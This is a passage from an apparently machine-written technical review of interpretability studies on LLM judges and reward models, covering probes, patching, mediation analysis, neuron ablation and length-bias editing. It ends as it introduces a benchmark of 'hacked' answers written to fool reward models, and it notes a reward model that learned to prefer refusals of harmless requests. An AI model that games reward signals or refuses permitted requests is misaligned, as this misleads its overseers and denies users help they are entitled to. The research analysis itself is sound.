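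The gap between activations and verdict also varies widely across benchmarks. The table gives mean accuracies over the 50 judges. The "length alone" column shows how well a classifier given only the answers' lengths predicts the human label.

| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Probe on residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
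| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

Compared with the verdict from both orders, the probe gains 0.39 on LLMBar and 0.22 on RewardBench 2, but less than 0.07 everywhere else. The simpler probe gains more over the verdict on benchmarks where length alone is a better predictor of the label (Spearman correlation 0.90). Mukherjee and Sitaram take this to mean that probing helps where surface features mislead the judge's output. The same pattern would appear if the probe itself benefited from length, and this seems to explain most of the gain on RewardBench 2. After they removed the surface features,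 the probe was only 0.086 better there than with shuffled labels.

They also tested judges that rate one answer at a time, so position and length could not bias a comparison. As they had predicted, probing brought no advantage. But on these tasks, the human ratings had almost no correlation with either the judges' ratings (−0.006 and 0.013) or the probes' (0.017 and −0.053), so the test cannot show whether the verdict loses any signal.

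### How early a change can flip the verdict

To find where the verdict forms, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each judge on a pair of answers, then on the same pair in swapped order. They copied the residual stream at the verdict position from the swapped run into the original one, at ten depths in turn. The "causal decision depth" is the earliest depth at which this copying flips the verdict for most pairs. Its median was 0.58 of the way through the network.

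They compared this with the depth at which the verdict first becomes readable, which they measured by passing each layer's vector through the judge's own output layer. The median depth for readability was 0.91. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the patch took effect before the verdict was readable.

The 0.58 is approximate because it comes from ten depths and only 8 to 12 pairs per judge. It also covers only pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. A judge that picks the first answer in both orders gives the same letter in both runs, so copying activations between the runs cannot change the letter at any depth. Such inconsistency is common. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) found that swapping the answers changed which one four small judges preferred on 32% to 50% of JudgeBench pairs, which happens when a judge gives the same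 letter in both orders.

There are good reasons for a patch to work earlier than a reading. Reading through the output layer finds only information that already points towards a particular word, so *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, treats a failure to read the answer in early layers as uninformative. Wong and colleagues found an example in two language models that answered questions with four options. In the middle layers, probes could tell the winning option's place in the list, but its letter became readable only in later layers, close to the point where the model had to answer. When they reassigned the letters but left the options in order, probes for the letter failed at the earlier position while probes for the place in the list still worked. The models seem to choose an option and then look up its letter. A judge that compares two answers is in effect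 answering a two-option question, so the same two steps could explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.91, though Mukherjee and Sitaram did not test for them.

Across the 39 judges, there was almost no correlation between how early a verdict can be changed and how much a probe gains (0.06, p = 0.73). This is evidence against using a successful probe to choose where to intervene, or a successful intervention to choose where to probe.

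### Removing position bias and length bias

A small number of attention heads produce part of the position bias. Ablating the highest-ranked heads reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while ablating random heads reduced it by about 3%. Ablating heads that Mukherjee and Sitaram selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. Of all their explanations, this one has the strongest evidence of faithfulness, because the effect is large, is specific to the selected heads, and carries over to new data. Roughly half of the bias remains, so other components must also contribute. The result has no direct counterpart in reward models, which score each response separately and so have no response order to bias them.

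Reading position bias from a judge is different from removing it. Shaik and colleagues trained probes on four judges to predict, from one order only, whether swapping the answers would change the preferred one. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a pair that flips above a pair that does not, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored between 0.621 and 0.850, better than a baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, output probabilities and choice with the answers' lengths (0.508 to 0.776). Shaik and colleagues say that this shows only that flips can be decoded. It is unknown whether the directions their probes use are related to the position heads.

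For length bias, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe to predict length and used its weight vector, scaled to length 1, as a direction û. They then removed that direction from the residual stream. For a single direction, the operation is

h′ = h − (û·h) û

The measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, which suggests that the judges ended with a slight preference for shorter answers. Agreement with human labels did not change. If length bias were the only thing keeping a sound internal assessment from determining the verdict, removing it should have raised agreement, particularly on benchmarks such as LLMBar. So the later layers do not simply start using the preference signal once the length signal is gone.

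Adding such directions to the activations instead of removing them flipped the verdict in about 67% of cases. Like the patching and ablation results, this is evidence of causal influence. Mukherjee and Sitaram, however, have not shown that a judge's verdict causally depends on the direction their preference probe reads, so they avoid saying that a judge "knows" the right answer. They also don't claim that probing beats a well-tuned retraining of the judge, or that a length classifier can predict every setting in which probing helps.

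### Mediation analysis, step by step

Nadaf found no positive relation between attribution and patching. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a weak one, and used mediation analysis to explain why it is weak. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this method from medical statistics to language models. They illustrate it with a drug that gives patients a headache, for which they take aspirin. The drug affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. To isolate the direct effect, researchers would give the drug but hold aspirin use at what it would have been without the drug. To isolate the indirect effect, they would withhold the drug but give the aspirin that patients would have taken with it. Researchers can't observe the same patient under all these conditions, but they can run a network on the same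 text under each one.

Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 31.5 to 2.4, or 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the proportional increase in this ratio, about 92.6. To find how much of the effect passes through one neuron, the mediator, they kept the word "nurse" and set that neuron to the value it takes for "man".

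The method can also divide up a component's influence on a reward model's score, with the component in place of the drug and all later components in place of the aspirin.

1. Run the model normally, and save the score and the output of every component.
2. Replace the chosen component's output c with another value c′, let all later components respond, and record the change in the score. This is the total effect.
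3. Replace c with c′ again, but hold every later component at its saved output. The change in the score is now the direct effect.
4. Subtract the direct effect from the total effect to get the indirect effect.

In step 3 no later component responds, so apart from the final rescaling, the score changes only by the change in the component's direct attribution. The same is true when a patch replaces the output of the last MLP. Direct attribution can measure only step 3. The same argument applies to a judge, except that w is the difference between the output directions for the two possible verdicts.

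Mukherjee and Sitaram found that 82% of the biased effect they traced through the judges was indirect (confidence interval 81% to 84%), so direct attribution would miss that share. MLP layers carried more of the indirect effect than attention layers (0.63 against 0.39, calculated separately, so they need not add up to 1).

### Why the rankings disagree

For each of the 41 judges, Mukherjee and Sitaram ranked components by direct attribution and by how much knocking them out changed the verdict. The mean Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.31, and it was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. At a correlation of 0.31, one ranking accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the other. Attribution was highest at layer 30, and the causal effect was highest at layer 18.

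Attribution ranks the components incorrectly because the indirect share of the effect differs between them. If exactly 82% of every component's effect were indirect, attribution would understate them all by the same factor and still rank them correctly. But suppose that knocking out P changes the output by 10, of which 1 is direct, and that knocking out Q changes it by 4, of which 3 is direct. Attribution then ranks Q first, although P has the larger total effect.

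The share of a component's effect that is direct depends on its depth. The last layer's contribution is all direct, whereas a component in layer 18 can also act through all the layers above it. Attribution therefore tends to favour late layers, as the peaks at layers 30 and 18 show. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model, where attribution and ablation disagreed in all but the late layers.

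The knockout ranking is not a perfect standard either. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) examined a well-studied circuit that the small language model GPT-2 uses to name the right person at the end of a sentence about two people. The circuit contains a main group of attention heads and a backup group that takes over if the main group fails. Patching each group alone made the backups seem more important, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14 for the main heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then repeated the test while holding randomly chosen later components at their normal values, so they could not compensate. Averaged over many such choices, the main heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 against 0.60. Mukherjee and Sitaram do not describe a correction of this kind, so some of the disagreement they measured may come from knockouts that underrate components with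 backups.

### Reward models: a good middle layer and a false 0.97

Mukherjee and Sitaram report less about reward models than about judges. The correlation between attribution and knockout effects was 0.32 for reward models, almost the same as for judges. An earlier analysis on saved activations had given about 0.97, but one of their null checks showed that this figure came from what they call a "random-head artifact". A null check repeats the analysis with random components. If these produce the same near-perfect agreement, the agreement comes from the method and is not evidence about the model.

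They do not explain how the artefact arose, but using saved activations could easily produce one. Later layers cannot respond to a change in a saved activation, so the simulated effect of removing a component is what it wrote along the reward direction, which is also its direct attribution. The two would agree for any component, including a random one, and just as well along a random reward direction. ("Head" can also mean a reward model's output layer, so the phrase may refer to an output layer with random weights.) Separating attribution from causal effect requires a run in which the later layers recompute.

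The gap between activations and output appears in reward models too. The final scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.055 with the human labels, whereas a reading from the best middle layer had 0.355. Neither number is high, and 0.055 is surprisingly low for this kind of model, since ArmoRM ranks 89% of RewardBench pairs correctly. One possible reason is that training uses only score differences within a prompt, so a correlation over many prompts could be low even if the model ranks each pair well. Mukherjee and Sitaram give too little detail to tell. They also do not say whether they chose the best layer on separate data. If they didn't, some of the 0.355 is due to chance.

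### A weak positive and a weak negative correlation

The two studies give different answers to nearly the same question.

| | Nadaf | Mukherjee and Sitaram |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 reward models | 41 judges, 5 reward models |
| Mean correlation | −0.256 (Skywork), −0.027 (ArmoRM) | 0.31 (judges), 0.32 (reward models) |
| Sample | 3 preference pairs per model | one ranking per model, stable over three random seeds |
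| Components | 64 whole attention and MLP layers | attention heads and MLPs |
| Intervention | copying activations from the rejected response | knocking the component out |

Chance in the choice of pairs probably does not explain the whole difference. Nadaf's six correlations average −0.14, with a standard error of 0.09. If they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.38 to 0.09, which excludes 0.32. They come from only two models, so they are not fully independent and the true interval is wider.

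The difference between the interventions matters more. Nadaf's patches may have missed the last token, which would understate the importance of the late layers that attribution ranks highest and so lower the correlation. A knockout avoids this error because it needs no second response. Even without an error, different interventions can produce different rankings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing the measure of success or the way of corrupting the input could lead to disparate conclusions about which parts of a model matter.

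For reward models, the 0.32 therefore deserves more weight than Nadaf's negative values, although it comes from only five models and Mukherjee and Sitaram describe it in a single sentence. Both studies support Nadaf's advice that attribution can suggest where to look but cannot replace an intervention. Their results differ on whether attribution is a poor guide or no guide at all. Running knockouts and correctly aligned patches on the same components in Skywork, using a few hundred preference pairs, would show how much of that difference comes from the method.

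## Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

Knockouts of layers and attention heads show how much a part matters, but not what it is for. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tried to find out what single neurons are for. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preference pairs, which has one part about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They started with six small language models (three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, up to 1.7 billion parameters) and trained each one separately on the helpful part, on the harmless part, and on both together, using three random seeds each time.

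The single-objective models ranked 69% to 75% of their own validation pairs correctly. The mixed models ranked 64% to 73% correctly and were worse at every size. Tanwar and Atanasova call this drop in accuracy "alignment tension" and looked for its cause in the models' neurons.

### Choosing neurons by activation size

A neuron here is one entry in the long intermediate vector inside an MLP layer. When its activation a is large, the neuron writes more of its own fixed vector into the residual stream. Tanwar and Atanasova give neuron j the score

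s_j = average of a_j(x) over the texts x in a dataset

and take the top 10% of all neurons in the model. The helpful model's neurons come from helpful data and the harmless model's from harmless data. Most of them sit in the late layers.

Tanwar and Atanasova compared this rule, which picks the neurons with the highest average activation, with two others. One follows *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and picks the neurons whose activations changed most from those of the base model. The other picks neurons at random. Zeroing the neurons with the highest average activation reduced accuracy on HH-RLHF test pairs most, so they kept that rule. The exception was GPT-2 large, where zeroing the neurons picked by either activation or change in activation hardly affected accuracy.

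Choosing a rule because it gives the largest drop is doubtful. A high average activation does not show that a neuron distinguishes preferred from rejected responses, or helpful from harmless text, because it could be equally active on both. The score difference between two responses depends only on what differs between them. Tanwar and Atanasova found that activations on preferred and rejected responses hardly differed, and concluded that mostly the same neurons process both. Other researchers choose neurons by their correlation with a property such as length, which at least requires the activation to vary with that property. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, a study of models that handle images and text, warn that ranking by activation size gives many false positives, because a highly active neuron may write information that later attention layers filter out.

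In SmolLM2, the rule also ignores a second number that multiplies the activation before the neuron writes to the residual stream. A neuron with a large activation can therefore still write almost nothing.

### Accuracy before and after ablation

Tanwar and Atanasova then zeroed the chosen neurons and tested the models on 25 task sets from three benchmarks, 17 about helpfulness and 8 about harmlessness. The harmless model lost about 12 points on the harmlessness tasks and gained 1 on the helpfulness tasks. The helpful model lost 7 on the helpfulness tasks and gained 5 on the harmlessness tasks. They conclude that the neurons promote their own objective and often suppress the opposing one.

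These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On the eight harmlessness tasks, the harmless model's accuracy fell by 22 to 30 points on six and rose by 25 and 27 points on the other two, where the correct choice is to answer a request that only sounds dangerous. The unaltered model was right on 5.76% of the examples in one of those two tasks. It had learned to prefer refusals even when refusing was wrong.

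A model that is wrong on 94% of pairs must reliably distinguish the two responses and score the wrong one higher, so accuracy far below chance does not show a lack of ability. Anything that adds noise to the model's scores will raise its accuracy towards 50%, whether or not the removed neurons were related to the task. The harmless model's accuracy on the easy AlpacaEval pairs rose by 17.56 points, from 17.83% to 35.39%, which is still below chance.

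This can be checked on the published averages. Chance accuracy is 50% on *RewardBench* (2024), which has two responses to choose from, and 25% on *RewardBench 2* (2025), which has four, one of them correct. The table gives accuracy before and after ablation for the 22 task sets from these two benchmarks, averaged over model sizes and seeds.

| Task set | Chance | Harmless model | Helpful model | Mixed model |
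|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 50 | 17.8 → 35.4 | 87.4 → 69.0 | 88.4 → 63.6 |
| AlpacaEval, hard | 50 | 15.9 → 34.3 | 95.6 → 74.0 | 94.2 → 65.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length | 50 | 37.5 → 43.9 | 79.1 → 54.9 | 76.7 → 53.6 |
| LLMBar, natural | 50 | 44.4 → 47.9 | 61.4 → 49.9 | 57.2 → 50.7 |
| LLMBar, neighbour | 50 | 74.3 → 62.3 | 23.5 → 31.1 | 21.4 → 38.5 |
| LLMBar, GPT instruction | 50 | 64.7 → 57.2 | 22.8 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 37.3 |
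| LLMBar, GPT output | 50 | 63.7 → 55.7 | 40.7 → 46.2 | 43.4 → 48.0 |
| LLMBar, manual | 50 | 65.5 → 56.8 | 20.7 → 31.4 | 20.9 → 37.9 |
| MT-Bench, easy | 50 | 36.3 → 47.2 | 79.2 → 55.0 | 72.0 → 48.2 |
| MT-Bench, medium | 50 | 47.5 → 47.8 | 65.3 → 51.1 | 59.0 → 50.7 |
| MT-Bench, hard | 50 | 49.4 → 50.9 | 64.0 → 54.1 | 64.1 → 53.6 |
| Maths solutions | 50 | 47.5 → 52.1 | 71.6 → 49.9 | 78.9 → 54.3 |
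| Factuality | 25 | 32.5 → 27.8 | 27.7 → 21.9 | 27.2 → 25.1 |
| Focus | 25 | 37.3 → 32.8 | 20.6 → 19.2 | 18.8 → 20.2 |
| Maths, four responses | 25 | 35.1 → 36.6 | 39.8 → 36.6 | 40.1 → 37.5 |
| Precise instructions | 25 | 26.3 → 25.1 | 23.3 → 24.0 | 22.6 → 25.8 |
| Do Not Answer | 50 | 88.7 → 66.6 | 11.2 → 27.4 | 31.2 → 37.0 |
| Refusals, dangerous | 50 | 95.8 → 71.9 | 0.2 → 14.1 | 41.6 → 37.8 |
| Refusals, offensive | 50 | 99.0 → 71.6 | 18.7 → 35.1 | 87.0 → 53.6 |
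| XSTest, should refuse | 50 | 98.7 → 71.2 | 11.5 → 27.5 | 86.1 → 52.4 |
| XSTest, should respond | 50 | 5.8 → 32.8 | 91.4 → 70.1 | 63.9 → 61.0 |
| Safety, four responses | 25 | 69.7 → 39.8 | 11.1 → 18.6 | 33.4 → 24.2 |

Of the 66 changes, 61 leave accuracy closer to chance. The largest of the five exceptions is the mixed model's drop of 3.7 points on dangerous refusals, and the other four move accuracy at most 1.5 points further from chance. The remaining three task sets come from RM-Bench, for which Tanwar and Atanasova give no chance level. If chance is 50%, five of the nine changes there also move towards it.

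For the harmless model, a crude formula for general damage reproduces the results well. Suppose ablation replaces the model's choice with a coin toss on a share q of the pairs. An accuracy of a per cent then changes by

q · (50 − a)

With q = 0.55, the formula predicts a rise of 17.7 points on easy AlpacaEval (actual 17.56), a fall of 27.0 on offensive refusals (actual 27.39) and a fall of 8.5 on manual LLMBar (actual 8.70). Its predictions are within 3.4 points of the actual changes on all 17 sets of pairs. A single value of q therefore accounts for both the losses on harmlessness tasks and the gains on helpfulness tasks, without requiring a neuron that suppresses helpfulness.

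No single value of q fits the helpful model, because q would have to be 0.28 for dangerous refusals and about 1 for the maths solutions. Damage may not affect all pairs equally, since a pair with a wide score gap can tolerate more noise before its ranking flips, but the formula gives no positive support in this case.

The averages also hide one case where accuracy moved past chance. After ablation, the harmless GPT-2 medium models rose from 6.0% to 70.9% on the XSTest prompts that deserve an answer and fell from 99.6% to 39.4% on those that deserve a refusal, whereas random choice would score about 50% on both. The ablation may have uncovered a preference for answering, or the damaged network may score longer responses higher, and refusals tend to be short.

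### What a control would have to show

When a model is already above chance on the opposing objective, removing neurons should lower its accuracy on that objective if the removal damages the model, but raise it if the neurons were suppressing the objective. The single-objective models rarely allow this test because each is far below chance on many of the tasks that the other does well.

Comparisons with other neurons would also help. Tanwar and Atanasova included random neurons when they compared selection rules on HH-RLHF pairs, but they drew them uniformly from the whole network, while the chosen neurons are mostly in late layers. Their tables of gains on the opposing tasks don't include random neurons. Chen and colleagues, who studied language models trained for safety, drew as many random neurons from each layer as there were chosen ones, and found that the random neurons had no effect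 on safety. For neurons chosen by activation size, the control should also match the average activation, because zeroing a highly active neuron is a larger change.

A single random ablation is not enough for a baseline. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure (2026)* repeated matched random ablations with ten seeds in small language models. For one circuit, the effect of random ablation averaged −0.5 points with a standard deviation of 5.1, so a single draw could easily have shown a sizeable effect. Ablating the circuit still did far more damage than ablating the random sets.

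Switching off a set of neurons can hurt a model more than switching off random ones even if the set serves many tasks. In *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph (2026)*, switching off a selected 0.12% of a language model's neurons cut average accuracy across six benchmarks from 60.6% to 37.1%, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.2 points. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points on a test of everyday common sense and 36.0 points on trivia questions, which suggests that many tasks need the selected neurons.

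Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose a direct measure called the specificity gap, which is the accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate other tasks' circuits. Across five language models and six tasks, circuits made of attention heads and MLP layers had gaps of 0.7 and 5.4 points under two selection methods. Circuits made of neurons had gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points under the same two methods. So neurons can be specific to a task, but Li and Subramani chose theirs by estimating how much patching each one would change the answer, not by average activation.

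A matched-damage control would address the return to chance most directly. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment (2026)*, which compares language models with brain data, recommends ablating increasing shares of the parameters and comparing sets of parameters that cause equal overall damage. For the harmless model, one could zero random late-layer neurons until its accuracy on refusals falls by about the same 25 points. If easy AlpacaEval then also rises by about 17 points, the rise is not evidence about the chosen neurons.

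### Zero or the average

The choice of replacement value matters more than usual here. *Thinking Sparks! (2025)* divides an activation into its average over a reference dataset and the deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. Zeroing the neurons with the highest averages therefore removes the largest constant contributions in the network. Later layers learned with those contributions present, so removing them can do damage even if the neurons carry no information about the response. *Thinking Sparks!* treats a large effect of zero ablation only as evidence that the network needs the component in the sense that removing it completely does damage.

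Tanwar and Atanasova tried mean ablation but dropped it because its results varied much more between runs than those of zero ablation. In their appendix, the harmless models at five of the six sizes still ranked 68% to 79% of pairs correctly after mean ablation, close to the intact models' 70% to 74% on validation pairs. After zero ablation, the same five ranked only 52% to 68% correctly. Much of the damage from zero ablation in these models therefore seems to come from removing the neurons' average activation. The sixth model, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters, fell to 22% under mean ablation.

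In the helpful models, by contrast, mean ablation left accuracy at 34% to 46% in four of the six sizes, lower than zero ablation did. The most extreme result is 6.69%, for a mixed model. A model that had only lost information would score about 50%, so either the altered model ranks almost every pair backwards or something in the evaluation went wrong, such as counting tied scores as errors. This result needs an explanation before anyone rejects mean ablation. Zero ablation's steadier results are not a strong argument for it either, since any method that reliably damages a network will reliably bring its accuracy near 50%.

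Neither zeroing an activation nor replacing it with its average is always less disruptive. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust (2024)* shares the usual preference for the average, but *On the importance of single directions for generalization (2018)* found that zeroing did significantly less damage in image classifiers. Li and Subramani found that the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for whole components, and of 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons picked by two different selection methods. They did not choose neurons for a high average, so zero was probably a less extreme value for their neurons than for neurons chosen that way.

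### Neurons that both objectives share

Tanwar and Atanasova measured the overlap between the helpful and harmless sets as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one set. The overlap was about 50%, against 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Two random tenths of a network would overlap by only about 5%, and the 30% is higher because the chosen neurons are concentrated in a few layers.

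If each set holds 10% of the neurons and the 50% overlap is a share of the two sets combined, the shared neurons make up 6.7% of the network, but the paper puts them under 5%. The 50% may instead be the share of each set that also appears in the other. Some overlap is expected because the helpful and harmless models started from the same pretrained network, and a neuron that is highly active whatever the text will appear in both sets. Comparing both sets with the top 10% of neurons in the pretrained network would show how much of the overlap existed before reward training.

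To see what the sets do, Tanwar and Atanasova zeroed them separately in the mixed model.

| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tasks (61.04% intact) | Helpfulness tasks (50.47% intact) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.00 | −4.40 |
| Harmless set only | −1.18 | −0.76 |
| Helpful set only | 0.00 | −0.83 |

They conclude that the shared neurons drive the mixed model's behaviour. But the shared neurons produce the familiar pattern of damage, in which accuracy drops where it was high (by 23 points on offensive refusals) and rises where it was low (by 11 to 15 points on three of the adversarial LLMBar sets).

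Zeroing the harmless-only neurons had a small average effect because gains on some task sets offset losses on others. Accuracy rose by 9.7 and 6.2 points on the two harmlessness sets that reward answering, and fell by 1.7 to 5.9 points on the other six. On XSTest prompts that deserve an answer, it rose from 62.3% to 68.5%, further above chance, whereas damage to the model would have lowered it. These neurons therefore seem to push the mixed model toward preferring refusals. This is the best evidence in the paper for neurons that work against the other objective, although the effect is modest and there is no random control. Zeroing the helpful-only neurons moved accuracy on most of the same task sets in the opposite direction, but by less than 2 points.

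### Patching between models

Ablation can show that the mixed model relies on the shared neurons, but not whether the two objectives require different activations from them. To test this, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations into the mixed model, once from the helpful model and once from the harmless model, and compared the changes in accuracy. They scored a task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

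On the harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.375 for random ones. Assuming every patch had some effect, the two patches moved accuracy in opposite directions about 75% of the time for shared neurons and about 31% for random ones. Ablation cannot provide this comparison. A patch inserts values that a working model uses, and general damage should move accuracy in the same direction whichever model the values come from. Disagreement between the patches therefore suggests that the activations encode different preferences.

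On the helpfulness tasks, however, the averages were −0.039 and +0.088, too close to zero to support a conflict there. The score also counts a change of 0.1 points as much as one of 20. Because the helpful and harmless models rank refusals in nearly opposite ways, copying any large part of their late layers might pull the mixed model in opposite directions. Only a comparison with random neurons from the same layers would rule this out, and Tanwar and Atanasova do not say whether their random neurons came from those layers.

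Chen and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment on language models that write responses, and reported the effect sizes. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained for safety, they patched about 15,000 shared neurons with activations from a version trained for helpfulness. This raised the helpfulness score by 9.3 and the harmfulness score by 9.7. Patching in the other direction lowered harmfulness by 12.9 and helpfulness by 3.5, and scores in two other model families changed in the same directions. Chen and colleagues' training method only rescaled activations, which keeps each neuron's role the same in both versions. Tanwar and Atanasova retrained all the weights, so the same neuron may do different things in the models they patched between.

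## Removing length and style bias by editing neurons and the reward head

Tanwar and Atanasova switched off neurons to find out what they do. Other researchers edit reward models to stop them preferring long, heavily formatted or overconfident responses. Even if a bias disappears after an edit, the edited part may not have caused it. The edit can mask the bias with a new preference that pushes the other way, and an edit at the output layer changes the score wherever in the network the bias arises.

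### Fixing neurons at their median

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, introduce a method called CIRM. They look for neurons whose activations correlate with five surface features of a response: its length, its numbers of paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks, and the share of its tokens that also occur in the prompt. They count entries in the attention layers' vectors as neurons, as well as entries in the MLPs. On 500 examples from RewardBench, they calculate the Spearman correlation between each feature and each neuron's activation at the last token, then select the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest for each feature. To score a new response, they hold the selected neurons at their median activations and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

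The reasoning comes from mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues explained with a drug, a disease and aspirin. Here the response x is the drug, the score is the disease, and the selected neurons m are the aspirin. An ordinary preference is the total effect of exchanging one response for the other:

r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

where m(x) stands for the activations that response x produces. CIRM instead calculates

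r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

with the same values m* for both responses. This is a controlled direct effect, the effect of the exchange while the mediator stays at a chosen value. In the medical example, every patient would get the same dose of aspirin.

Suppose a score is the content quality plus half the activation of one length neuron. A correct, short answer with content quality 2 and activation 1 scores 2.5. A wrong, long answer with content quality 1 and activation 4 scores 3 and wins. With the neuron held at its median of 2, the scores are 3 and 2, so the correct answer wins by 1, which is the controlled direct effect.

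This calculation is exact for the neurons the researcher fixes. It gives the preference without length bias only if those neurons carry all of length's influence on the score and nothing else. If a second, unselected neuron also adds half a point per unit of length, the wrong answer still wins after the edit, by 4 to 3.5. If the first neuron also responds to useful detail, the edit removes a preference the model should have. A correlation with length cannot establish either condition. Shinoda and colleagues chose the median over zero and over copying the other response's activations because it did best on reward model benchmarks.

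### A length bias that survives the edit

They tested CIRM on two reward models, GRM, with 2 billion parameters, and FsfairX, which is built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They compared it with a plain length penalty that subtracts 0.001 points per character. The first three rows of the table give accuracy in per cent. In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the worse response has the more elaborate style. The last row gives the share of new pairs in which the reward model labels the longer response as better.

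| | GRM | with CIRM | with penalty | FsfairX | with CIRM | with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, longer response is better | 89.94 | 90.17 | 88.14 | 95.14 | 95.25 | 93.45 |
| RewardBench, shorter response is better | 89.34 | 89.42 | 90.99 | 77.93 | 78.02 | 85.12 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 45.68 | 47.59 | 51.25 | 49.82 | 49.04 | 59.55 |
| Labels that favour the longer response | 54.85 | 51.71 | 25.65 | 63.19 | 63.35 | 41.11 |

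FsfairX has a length bias. It is 95% accurate when the better response is longer and 78% accurate when it is shorter. Editing it with CIRM raised the lower figure by 0.09 percentage points. The published percentages are consistent with a subset of 1,210 pairs. If that is the size, the edit corrected one more pair than it broke, while the length penalty corrected 87 more than it broke. When the edited FsfairX labelled new pairs, it favoured the longer response as often as before.

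FsfairX's length bias does not depend on the neurons that CIRM fixed. Those neurons may track length without affecting the score, or other neurons may carry the same information and sustain the bias without them. Shinoda and colleagues found that the neurons with the strongest correlations sit mostly in early layers, and concluded that the models pick up surface features there. This shows where length can be read, but the intervention on FsfairX does not support the further claim that the bias comes from those neurons.

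The results for GRM are somewhat better. Its labels favoured the longer response less often, and the share that favoured the response with more exclamation marks fell from 67.61% to 61.90%. General damage to a model would also move these shares towards 50%, but damage is an unlikely explanation because GRM's overall accuracy on RewardBench did not fall (88.96% before, 89.13% after). The selected neurons probably contribute to these biases, but the main comparisons do not include fixing the same number of random neurons, so it is unknown how specific the effect is to the selected ones.

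A search over k selected 21,500 neurons in GRM (1.7% of the total) but only 1,900 in FsfairX (0.085%). Shinoda and colleagues say this difference probably explains the weaker effect in FsfairX. The search tried 100 of 16,807 possible settings on the same 500 examples that supplied the correlations. The paper's example of a corrected error is less impressive than it looks, because FsfairX's scores were practically tied before the edit, at −3.0312 for a false, well-formatted answer and −3.0468 for a true, plain one. The gap of 0.0156 is the smallest step that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent at that size.

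### Better language models from the edited labels

Shinoda and colleagues used the reward models to label responses to 60,000 prompts and trained language models on the labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more likely without a separate reinforcement learning stage. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. With labels from the edited FsfairX, a Llama 3 model won 51.19% of comparisons instead of 49.74%. After a statistical correction for length, it won 39.49% instead of 37.78%. A Gemma 2 model gained about 2 percentage points on both measures.

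A weaker length bias cannot explain these gains, because the labels favoured longer responses as often as before and the Llama model's answers became only 1% shorter. The edit may have improved the labels in some other way, or the gains may be due to chance. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points, not counting variation between training runs.

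The ablations also suggest that the gain is due to chance. The whole edit raised the length-corrected win rate by 1.71 points. Leaving the length neurons out of the edit lowered it by 2.39 points, and leaving out the neurons for exclamation marks, 100 of the 1,900, lowered it by 2.43. Both losses are larger than the total gain, so either the groups of neurons depend strongly on one another or two training runs can easily differ by a couple of points.

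### Subtracting directions from the reward direction

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits only the output layer, not the neurons. The team first built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a "hacked" one that is worse but designed to score well. For 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, GPT-5-mini rewrote a sound answer to add one fault, such as an invented court case or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students supervised by attorneys reviewed the pairs. The hacked answers are on average 1% longer than the sound ones, so length alone cannot explain a reward model's errors here. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar.

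HARVE edits a reward model in four steps.

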